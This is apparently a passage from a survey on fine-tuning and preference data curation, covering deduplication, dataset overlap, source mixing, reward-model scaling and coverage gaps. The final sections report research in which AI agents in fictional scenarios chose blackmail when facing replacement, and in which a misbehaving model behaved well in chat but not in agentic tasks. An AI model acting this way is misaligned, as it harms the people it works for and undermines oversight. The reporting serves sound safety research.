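A program can then calculate the similarity of the marked pairs and remove only those above a cutoff. Two collections of reasoning questions, *NaturalReasoning* (2025) and *MegaScience* (2025), use cutoffs of 0.55 and 0.6, while a sample configuration in *CuratorKIT* uses 0.85. With three-word shingles, a cutoff of 0.6 would remove the second problem about Sara, but a cutoff of 0.85 would keep it.

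Removing near-duplicates can be a mistake, depending on the dataset's purpose. *NaturalReasoning* sets a low similarity cutoff to drop questions that need the same reasoning, but a team teaching arithmetic may want the same problem with many different numbers. Removal does more harm when a small change reverses the right answer, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe" in a question about mushrooms. Such pairs stop a reward model from ignoring the prompt, the shortcut that Mao and colleagues found. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoids MinHash because prompts with the same template can differ in critical details.

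MinHash also misses paraphrases. "Summarize this email" and "Give me the gist of this message" share one of their nine distinct words, so 20 bands of 5 hashes would catch the pair about 0.03% of the time.

### Semantic deduplication

To catch paraphrases, *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) embeds every example, groups the embeddings into clusters with k-means, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster. Pairs above a threshold count as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the example least similar to the cluster's centre and removes the rest. With a million prompts in 1,000 equal clusters, comparing only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons from about 500 billion to 500 million, but it misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

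With a strict threshold, the method removes only reworded copies. A looser threshold also removes separate examples on the same subject, which makes deduplication a form of subset selection. Abbas and colleagues give the example of photos of two different golden retrievers in different parks.

*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims, removes claims with a similarity of 0.70 or more. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pretraining project, describes 0.95 as a typical threshold but finds that even a fixed cutoff near that value removes too much, so it uses weighted votes for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00. The same similarity score also means different things with different embedding models. Similarity thresholds can also wrongly remove problems that differ in only one number, because their embeddings may be almost identical.

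### Task shares in preference datasets

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model assign every prompt in five open DPO datasets to one of twelve task categories. One dataset contains only code. These are the main shares in the other four, where TuluDPO is the preference mix from Tülu 3:

| | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 273,000 | 60,000 | 44,000 | 11,000 |
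| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Planning | 1.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Effective number of categories | 6.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

The last row gives the entropy of all twelve shares, calculated with the formula used for clusters. TuluDPO is more than 25 times as large as HelpSteer, yet its prompts are spread only slightly more evenly over the categories. Its size does give it more examples of rare tasks. Planning makes up 1.9% of TuluDPO and 6.0% of HelpSteer, but TuluDPO has about 5,200 planning examples and HelpSteer has about 640.

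Twelve categories are too coarse to reveal repeated topics, since "information seeking" covers both tax law and birdwatching. The labels are also uncertain, because the same paper puts mathematics at 16.7% of TuluDPO in one breakdown, which matches the main text, and at 5.3% in another.

### Templates in WildChat

Conversations with real users can be very repetitive. WildChat consists of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, searched a version with about 3.2 million conversations for templates, which they defined as the same first 500 characters appearing in at least 100 conversations. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the dataset.

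The most common template sets up a chatbot for group chats in the game Blockman Go and occurs 200,698 times. Another, with 145,547 conversations, turns ideas into prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A third asks for synthetic training data and occurs 44,020 times, so some of the conversations collected as real use are other people's data generation. Nine of the ten most common templates occur in bursts after September 2024, which suggests that programs sent them.

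Conversations can share a template without being duplicates. One template asks for recipe translations, and the recipe may differ each time. Exact matching would keep all of these prompts as distinct, even though they ask for the same task. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) still had 2.3 million unique prompts after removing duplicates and empty strings from WildChat.

Researchers who use WildChat have handled the templates differently. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate users, counted repeated seven-token sequences in opening prompts and found one template in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behaviour, groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. That would cut the Blockman Go template from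 200,698 conversations to five while keeping the task in the data.

Some repetition reflects what people want. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many repeated prompts, within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. If thousands of people ask the same question, removing all but one copy makes the data less like actual use. Thousands of requests from one program, however, are much weaker evidence of demand. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the number of distinct IP addresses in WildChat rose sharply at the same time as the templates.

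WildChat's topics are unusual even before the bursts. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its conversations from before September 2024 with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. These are the shares for people active on ten days or fewer, as labelled by GPT-4o-mini:

| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Business and finance | 6.4% | 9.2% |
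| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Home and auto | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Bing Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since people may bring different requests to a search company's assistant. But the gap shows that removing every duplicate from WildChat can still leave far too little data on some everyday subjects.

### Overlap between datasets

Merging datasets can add the same material twice. Most new open fine-tuning datasets rework existing data, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares such datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets through their documentation. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

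They also searched for examples whose instruction, input and answer all matched exactly. Only 17 of the 83 datasets had a duplicate rate above 1%, but the rate was 46.48% for open-instruct-v1, 27.96% for opc-sft-stage2 and 23.12% for codeforces-cots. Open-instruct-v1 had so many duplicates because its sources included the same Self-Instruct data more than once.

These rates understate prompt reuse because an old prompt with a new answer does not count as a match. Preference datasets often reuse prompts with new answers. TuluDPO includes UltraFeedback as a source, and Djuhera and colleagues describe the overlap as substantial. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) collected five new answers to each of its UltraFeedback prompts. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts from HH-RLHF, HelpSteer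 and RewardBench. Merging all these datasets would add many preference pairs but few new prompts.

Reuse can also put test questions into training data. UltraFeedback took some of its instructions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Li and colleagues found 37.95% of the Omni-MATH benchmark in Caco-1.3M, which inherited the problems from its sources without including the benchmark directly.

Larger datasets were not reliably more varied. The Vendi Score was 438 for OpenHermes-2.5 (615,000 examples), 376 for the Tülu 3 SFT mix (939,000), and 133 for OpenThoughts3 (1.2 million). Li and colleagues sampled only from datasets with no traceable source and removed near-duplicates with MinHash, and the resulting 570,000 prompts scored 452. Part of the difference reflects purpose, since a reasoning dataset should be narrower than a general one. A higher Vendi Score also does not guarantee a better model.

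New general-purpose sources also seem to be getting rarer. The family tree contains 41 from 2024 and five from 2025. Timing probably explains some of that drop, because a dataset enters the tree as a source only after someone has built on it.

### Synthetic prompts from a few seeds

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known method for growing a large set of prompts from a small one. It started with 175 tasks written by people and prompted GPT-3 with eight tasks at a time to generate new ones, which were added to the pool and used as examples in later rounds. Alpaca's 52,000 examples came from a modified version of this method.

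To limit repetition, *Self-Instruct* compares each new instruction with every instruction already in the pool and keeps it only if all the ROUGE-L scores are below 0.7. Suppose two instructions have m and n words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

These invented pairs show how the filter works:

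| Existing instruction | New instruction | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this sentence into French | Translate this sentence into German | 0.80 | Rejected |
| Write a poem about the sea | Write a poem about autumn rain | 0.67 | Kept |
| Summarize this email | Give me the gist of this message | 0.20 | Kept |

The filter rejects an instruction that differs from an existing one only in the language requested, but keeps a paraphrase. It limits how similar any two instructions can be, but not how many can be requests for a poem. A generator that repeats the same topics can therefore fill the pool with them, as long as it varies the wording.

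Such variation can be worth little, as Jung and colleagues found when they generated mathematics problems from many personas but few seeds. A word-overlap filter would probably have passed many of those problems, because a new character and setting change much of the text. The filter also works only during generation, so it could not stop open-instruct-v1 from later including the same *Self-Instruct* examples several times.

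Mathematics data depends heavily on a few seed datasets. In the family tree from Li and colleagues, 19 datasets draw directly on the MATH benchmark and 14 on GSM8K, each of which has only about 7,500 training problems. Another 13 draw on NuminaMath, which builds on both. Hundreds of thousands of later examples may therefore be variations on the same few thousand problems, though the tree does not show how much each later dataset changed them.

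### Measured effects of removing duplicates

Few experiments measure what removing duplicates from instruction data does to a model. The clearest comes from *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that tests recipes for reasoning data. It compared three levels of deduplication on science questions, with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. These are average scores on code, mathematics and science tests:

| Deduplication | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
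|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Fuzzy | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Averaged over the three columns, exact deduplication did not change the score and fuzzy deduplication lowered it by 0.6 points. With 16 answers per question, both methods scored slightly higher than no deduplication, but the gain is about as large as the reported uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.5 points per score. The methods do not rank consistently on the science scores either.

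The benefit should depend on how repetitive the original data was. Most real datasets fall between a pool with hardly any duplicates and the heavily copied sets that Yang and colleagues tested, so neither experiment shows how much removing templates from WildChat, for example, would help.

The evidence on preference data is less direct. Re-pairing the answers to existing UltraFeedback prompts did not help Tülu 3, but that experiment added pairs instead of removing repeated prompts. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by merging and deduplicating five other datasets, and it outperformed TuluDPO with 30% fewer pairs. However, they also filtered it by prompt quality and reward, so deduplication may have contributed little.

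*TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting fine-tuning results before a full run, uses the share of all pairs of examples that are near-duplicates as one of its signals. When this share was high, loss tended to fall little in a short trial run, though this correlation could have other causes. The measure is hard to compare with other duplicate rates because it counts pairs rather than examples. If a dataset contains 5,000 distinct examples twice each, half of it is redundant, but only 0.01% of its pairs are duplicates.

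Results from pretraining do not fill this gap. Abbas and colleagues removed half of a collection of 440 million captioned images with almost no loss in performance, while *FineWeb2* found that the benefit of deduplicating web text varied considerably between languages. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them for several epochs, which already repeats every example. In preference data, a second pair of answers to the same prompt is a new comparison, so deleting it as a duplicate discards a label that someone may have paid for.

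## Adding sources and volume in open training projects

The choice of question sources greatly affected reasoning scores in OpenThoughts, while deduplication hardly did. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, tested 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating some if the source was too small. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on the best programming source, a forum where people compete to write the shortest program, averaged 38.8 over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The model trained on the worst, a set of database queries, averaged 21.6.

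### Mixing sources in OpenThoughts

The team then ranked the sources in each field and mixed the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, always using 31,600 questions. Dataset size stays fixed, but quality does not, because each larger mixture includes lower-ranked sources. The table therefore compares each mixture's score with the average score of its sources used alone. That average assumes that the team ranked sources by their overall results. All scores are for tests in the same field as the questions.

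| Sources | Code: mixed | Code: alone | Mathematics: mixed | Mathematics: alone | Science: mixed | Science: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 41.4 | 40.3 |
| 16 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 40.3 | 36.5 |

One source was best for mathematics and two were best for code and science. Using sixteen instead lowered scores by 9.8 points in mathematics, 6.5 in code and 4.5 in science. Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than the diversity gained by mixing them.

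In code and science, however, the widest mixtures scored three to four points higher than the average of their individual sources, so variety may have helped, though not enough to make up for the weaker sources. In mathematics, every mixture of two or more sources scored below the average of its sources. A team that had not ranked its sixteen programming sources would therefore do better to mix them all than to pick one at random, but in mathematics it would do better to pick one.

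These differences are rough, since the two figures in the first row differ by one to two points even though both come from training on the same single source. Some small sources may have done badly alone because the team had to repeat their questions, which would exaggerate the benefit of mixing. The last science row presumably covers all 14 sources, since the team tested no others.

### Why narrow tests favour narrow sources

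The sources were ranked and the mixtures evaluated on the same eight tests, so the top sources were the ones that best fitted those tests. The three code tests consist largely of contest-style problems. The average score on these three was 27.5 after training on a collection of competitive programming questions and 7.8 after training on requests for web-interface code. These scores provide little evidence of which model would build a better web page.

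Guha and colleagues held out four more tests until the end, but three of them also cover contest mathematics or programming. The fourth, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, spans many subjects. The starting model scored 12.7 on it and the final model scored 10.2. The drop may be due to chance, but the large gains elsewhere show no sign of carrying over to this test.

Covering several fields mattered more than breadth within one field. In the mixing experiments, models trained only on mathematics questions averaged 7 to 13 on the code tests, below the starting model's 17, while models trained only on code questions averaged 21 to 27. Training on code transferred much better to mathematics. Models trained only on code questions averaged 50 to 55 on the mathematics tests, compared with 50 to 60 for models trained only on mathematics questions. The advice to use one or two good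 sources therefore applies within each field, and the final dataset drew on five sources across all three fields.

### More answers and more examples

The project also tested using fewer questions with more answers to each. With sixteen answers per question, 31,600 examples need only 1,975 questions. For code, without deduplication, the overall average was 39.8 with one answer per question, 41.2 with four and 41.3 with sixteen. Extra answers did not hurt performance in science either. In mathematics, with exact duplicates removed, one answer per question was best, at 41.7, followed by sixteen at 40.1 and four at 39.2. The full results and the appendix both support using one answer for mathematics, although the main text gives four as the best choice.

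Guha and colleagues chose sixteen answers per question in every field because this makes a dataset easier to enlarge. Their final 1.2 million examples therefore contain only about 75,000 questions, which helps explain the low Vendi Score that Li and colleagues measured for the dataset. Reasoning answers are long, so a model can still learn a good deal from a second solution to a problem it has already seen.

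Scores rose as the dataset grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and the full dataset raised the average on the eight tests to 63.3. With the same teacher model, the best sets of 31,600 examples from a single field reached 44.2. The full dataset also combined all three fields, so its size accounts for only part of that difference.

### Preference mixtures

Changing the mixture of prompts made less difference for preference data in Tülu 3 (Lambert et al., 2024), where average scores across many combinations ranged only from 60.54 to 62.27. Lambert and colleagues also had a language model write new prompts from the viewpoints of many invented people. The prompts with precise instructions improved instruction following, but the mathematics and code prompts improved neither skill. New prompts for a weak skill may not help if the ranked answers are poor examples of it.

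A year later, *Olmo 3* found that more DPO data did not steadily improve results, and it focused much of its effort on the contrast between the two answers in each pair. It reports that this improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieved. For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, it added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage concise replies. These additions were meant to produce particular behaviours rather than to add sources for variety.

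Djuhera and colleagues compared preference datasets more systematically, by training the same models on each one and on their own combination, UltraMix. These are average scores on 14 tests for two models that had already been through SFT:

| Preference data | Approximate pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
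| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The largest single dataset was the best, but ORPO did slightly better than UltraFeedback despite having fewer pairs. Training on a fifth dataset, which contains only code, raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen gained almost as much on HumanEval without losing anything on ARC-C, so the harm from training on narrow data can evidently depend on the model.

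UltraMix takes pairs from all five datasets. For the first version, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs with well-written prompts whose preferred answer also scored higher under a separate reward model. They also removed duplicates and the pairs whose preferred answers scored lowest. This version beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models they tried. The final version beat it on all eight, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs.

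This is good evidence that a smaller dataset can be better, but it only weakly supports the idea that adding sources helped. Most UltraMix pairs come from TuluDPO. In TuluDPO and the other general datasets, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs, so the filter removed many doubtful labels. Djuhera and colleagues report that filtering by quality, task or reward alone was insufficient, and they credit the combination of these filters.

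We also cannot tell from the table whether more mathematics or more general questions produced the later gains, because either the recipe or the published task shares must be wrong. According to the recipe, the second version added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs to the first. But the shares imply that mathematics fell from about 42,000 pairs to 41,000 and code from 29,000 to 27,000, while information-seeking pairs rose by 14,000. The last step supposedly added 3,000 pairs in total, but the shares imply 11,000 more information-seeking pairs.

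### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

The best case for dataset size comes from reward models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. Each pair has two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) counts as preferred. They trained models of three sizes on these pairs, using each pair at most once, and tracked the loss on tests from outside Stack Exchange.

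| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: answers with planted errors, or polished but off-topic | Improved with volume | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: mathematics, code, knowledge and exact instructions | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved on all six |
| Subjective: preferences of people or GPT-4 in open conversation | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

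Where the loss improved, it followed a power law, with each doubling of the data lowering it by roughly the same percentage. Going from 7.5 to 15 million pairs lowers the loss by about the same percentage as going from 75,000 to 150,000, so the absolute gains shrink steadily as the dataset grows.

Some of the benefit came from the model learning to rely less on answer length. Longer answers usually win on Stack Exchange, and the model learned this almost at once. Early in training, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was preferred, but only 57% when the shorter one was. Accuracy then stayed about level on the first kind of pair, but kept rising on the second with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A small dataset may contain too few pairs where the shorter answer wins to correct this bias.

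The same change may have hidden progress on the subjective tests, because many judges favor long answers. Wang and colleagues had the largest model choose the best of 256 answers to each test prompt. Results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs, but those on Arena Hard, which instructs its judge to value concise answers, kept improving until 10 million. Adjusting for length and formatting made the benefit of a larger model clearer, but adding data still did not improve the subjective losses.

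The number of prompts probably grew along with the number of pairs, since the team drew pairs from individual questions, so scaling up doesn't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more pairs. A smaller experiment tests topic variety by training the 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of Stack Exchange and on two other forums. The averages below cover five groups of reward-model tests.

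| Source of the pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all sites | 71.7 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 71.9 |
| Stack Overflow, with rare topics sampled more often | 71.8 |
| Mathematics site only | 71.6 |
| The other 170 or so sites | 71.8 |
| Quora | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 62.3 |

Changing the topic moved the average by at most 0.3 points, compared with nine points for changing the forum. A reward model trained only on mathematics questions did as well as one trained on the whole site. This fits Li, Sun and Deng's argument that one domain can be enough to teach a habit that is right in every domain, such as preferring correct and relevant answers.

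Wang and colleagues' conclusion that human preferences do not depend on the domain is too strong, because the averages hide some differences. For example, training on the mathematics data scored 2.5 points higher than training on the full site on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code, but 1.7 points lower on RMB, which covers general helpfulness and harmlessness. All the Stack Exchange sites have similar voting habits, so training on one of them may cover most of what the others could teach. Those habits do not cover everything, however. Late in the large runs, the models became worse at handling harmless requests that look dangerous.

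A team with little preference data of its own can benefit most from this kind of volume. After fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct solution in 69.9% of mathematics pairs, compared with 77.2% when it had first trained on the forum data. With about 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, training on the forum data first raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 83.0%.

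### Checking labels at scale

More data improved results on subjective tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where the team checked the labels first. The team gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. Annotators labelled a small part by hand, and language models judged many more pairs using similar human-labelled examples as references. Reward models trained on the results then determined which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to send back for another judgment.

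An experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, separates the effect of volume from the effect of checking. A model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set. With checked pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew, and rose most in the last stage, which added the most data. But about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

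The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor of the same size. It also improved from 49.3% to 86.5% on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. In the *WorldPM* experiments, test loss on Chatbot Arena preferences did not improve with more data. Forum voters probably reward somewhat different qualities from those that Chatbot Arena users prefer, and adding more votes will not correct that.

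Careful checking took a lot of human effort but was hard to replace. In a test on one round of data, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 when annotators also had written guidance, a search engine and language models to consult.

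The tasks in this dataset of 40 million pairs are less evenly spread than those in much smaller datasets. Information seeking makes up 40.4% and coding 32.7%, and the effective number of categories is about 4.5, compared with 5.9 to 6.7 in the four general DPO datasets that Djuhera and colleagues labelled under the same scheme. As in TuluDPO, size still helps with rare tasks. Planning makes up only 0.62% of the pairs, but that is about 250,000 examples. The team removed only examples in which the conversation and both answers matched, so there may be far fewer distinct prompts than pairs.

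The team also improved results by relabelling some of the 14 million pairs it had discarded. It reversed the ranking where its checks favoured the rejected answer and added the reversed pairs to the training data, which raised the average over seven test suites from 85.8 to 88.6. The reversed pairs came from the same public collections as the rest, so they probably added few new kinds of prompt.

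## Behaviours left untrained by gaps in coverage

Better labels cannot help with kinds of prompt that a dataset lacks, and average scores can hide the resulting failures. If one kind of prompt makes up 2% of a test and the model's score on it drops from 80 to 20, the overall score drops by only 1.2 points, which a small improvement elsewhere would cancel out. If the test also lacks that kind of prompt, the failure will not show up.

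A model that fails on a kind of prompt missing from its fine-tuning data may never have learned the right behaviour, or it may have learned it in pretraining and lost it when fine-tuning on other prompts changed its weights. The simplest way to tell which happened is to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

Many gaps are harmless. *LIMA* examined 20 answers to prompts that resembled none of its model's 1,000 training examples, even in format, and found that 20% failed and 45% were excellent. In a random sample of 50 answers, mostly to prompts with a related training example, 12% failed and 50% were excellent. These samples are too small to reliably show a difference between the two groups.

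### Multilingual question answering in Tülu 2

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on about 326,000 instruction examples and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback. Both datasets were mostly English, and neither deliberately included other languages. One of the tests, TydiQA, asks questions in several languages and supplies a passage containing the answer. These are the scores at three model sizes:

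| Training | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 51.2 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| SFT of a small set of added weights | 49.2 | 54.6 | 60.9 |
| SFT of all weights | 46.4 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| SFT of all weights, then DPO | 44.5 | 39.7 | 35.8 |

The pretrained models did best, so fine-tuning must have weakened an ability they already had. At 13 billion parameters, the average score did not show this loss. DPO lowered the TydiQA score by 13.5 points, but the average over seven tests rose by 0.1, mostly because AlpacaEval rose by 10.6.

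Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of multilingual data, and suggest adding some at both stages. They did not test this, and longer answers could be part of the explanation. TydiQA scores the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. If the reference has two words and the model puts both in a ten-word sentence, P is 0.2, R is 1 and the score is only 0.33. DPO made answers on AlpacaEval 15% longer at 7 billion parameters, 37% longer at 13 billion and 40% longer at 70 billion. The TydiQA losses follow the same order, at 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points.

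Results from different SFT datasets support the same conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on ShareGPT conversations, which tend to have long answers, scored 24.0. One trained on an earlier mixture with more of the FLAN data, where many answers are very short, scored 52.9. The published scores cannot separate the effect of language from that of format. Asking English questions in the same format would show how much of the loss is due to language.

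### Step labels for mathematics only

A dataset can include a task and still lack the kind of feedback that would help with it. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, whereas a process reward model scores each step. Hou and colleagues trained both kinds on a mixture of about 40% general conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% code. For the process models, only the mathematics solutions had step labels. A program produced these labels by having a model continue from each step several times and checking how often the model reached the right answer.

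The team then had the reward models pick the best of 64 solutions. The process models beat the outcome models at every size on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Results were mixed on science questions and programming. The 9-billion-parameter process model did better than its outcome counterpart on programming but worse on science, while the 32-billion-parameter models showed the opposite pattern.

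The direction of the effect depends on model size, so these results are better evidence that the advantage failed to transfer than that step labels do harm. However, the smaller process model failed almost completely on science questions, even when a different model wrote the candidate answers. Hou and colleagues recommend step labels for every task developers care about, but they had no reliable way to produce them outside mathematics, so they used outcome reward models in their own reinforcement learning.

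### Reward models and stated preferences

Preference data may also lack examples in which the prompt changes which answer is better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 sets of prompts and answers to test whether reward models can handle such cases.

Each set starts from a prompt in an existing chat, writing, reasoning or safety dataset. Language models write four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each trait has five levels, and any two answers must differ by at least eight levels in total. A model then reads all four answers and writes four new prompts, each best answered by a different one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to twelve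 prompts per set. For mathematics and code, the pipeline also checks that the answers are correct, so a reward model cannot succeed by spotting mistakes.

This design catches reward models that ignore the prompt, the shortcut that Mao and colleagues found. Such a model would rank the four answers in the same order every time. Each answer is the right choice for a quarter of the prompts, so the model would pick the right one exactly 25% of the time and rank half of the pairs correctly. The first row of the table shows this hypothetical model.

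| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Right answer chosen from four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking answers one at a time | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained on tens of millions of pairs, ranked the most pairs correctly of the 24 configurations tested, but it still chose the wrong answer for about half of the prompts. A version based on Llama 3.1 ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly, only 3.3 points more than the corresponding model from the previous Skywork generation, whereas the new generation had gained 15 points on Chatbot Arena preferences. The extra data apparently taught the models mostly which answers people like in general.

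A coverage gap is a plausible explanation for these scores, but Zhou and Li did not test it by training a reward model on prompts with stated preferences. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because they report no human accuracy and some of the intended answers may be debatable, especially since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The benchmark is limited to style and to English.

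### From chat to agents

Coverage gaps can be more serious when a model works as an agent, using tools such as email or a web browser over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the usual safety training methods leave such a gap. Those methods mostly compare two written answers to one short prompt. An agent receives long, messy input, where the key fact may be one line in an email. It also takes actions, reacts to their results, and runs inside software that gives it memory and helps it plan.

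They describe their evidence as preliminary, but one study they cite comes close to a direct demonstration. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard RLHF to a model that had already learned to misbehave. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in refusal rates. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of harmful requests for information, but only 18% and 9%, respectively, of harmful requests to carry out a task with tools.

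To fill the gap, *AgentAlign* began with 240 sequences of actions common in harmful activities. It turned these into specific requests for simulated tools, and added legitimate requests that use the same sequences. In the training data, the model refuses the harmful requests and completes the legitimate ones. The full dataset has 18,749 examples, including some of general tool use. *AgentAlign* fine-tuned three small models on this data and tested them on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

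| | Ministral-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Functionary-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused, before | 0.0% | 21.6% | 52.8% |
| Harmful tasks refused, after | 79.5% | 85.8% | 88.6% |
| Harmless tasks refused, before | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Harmless tasks refused, after | 2.8% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Score on harmless tasks, before | 69.1% | 53.4% | 45.9% |
| Score on harmless tasks, after | 63.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% |

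Without the legitimate requests, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, so data that taught only refusal would have fixed the gap in refusals but made the model worse at harmless tasks.

The team also tried telling the untrained models to refuse harmful requests. This doubled Qwen's refusal rate, to 44.3%, but raised Ministral's only to 0.6%. Qwen could apparently already recognize many harmful tasks but did not refuse them by default. Ministral may never have learned to refuse tasks of this kind. After fine-tuning, the same instruction raised Ministral's refusal rate from 79.5% to 88.6%.

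Both the training data and the test consist of requests to do something harmful with tools. The results therefore show that developers can fill this gap, but they provide little evidence about other risks from agents.

### Dilemmas that Claude's safety training had missed

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* placed models in fictional situations where they could reach their goals only by harmful means. For example, an agent with access to a company's email might learn that the company plans to replace it and find a secret it could use for blackmail. Models from several developers often chose the harmful action. When the study came out, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

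In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, rather than safety training rewarding the behaviour by mistake or training for other skills causing it. Nearly all of the safety data consisted of chat without tools, and in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from stories about dangerous AI.

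Two observations support this. Misbehaviour became less common during further reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that training were the cause. It was also more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

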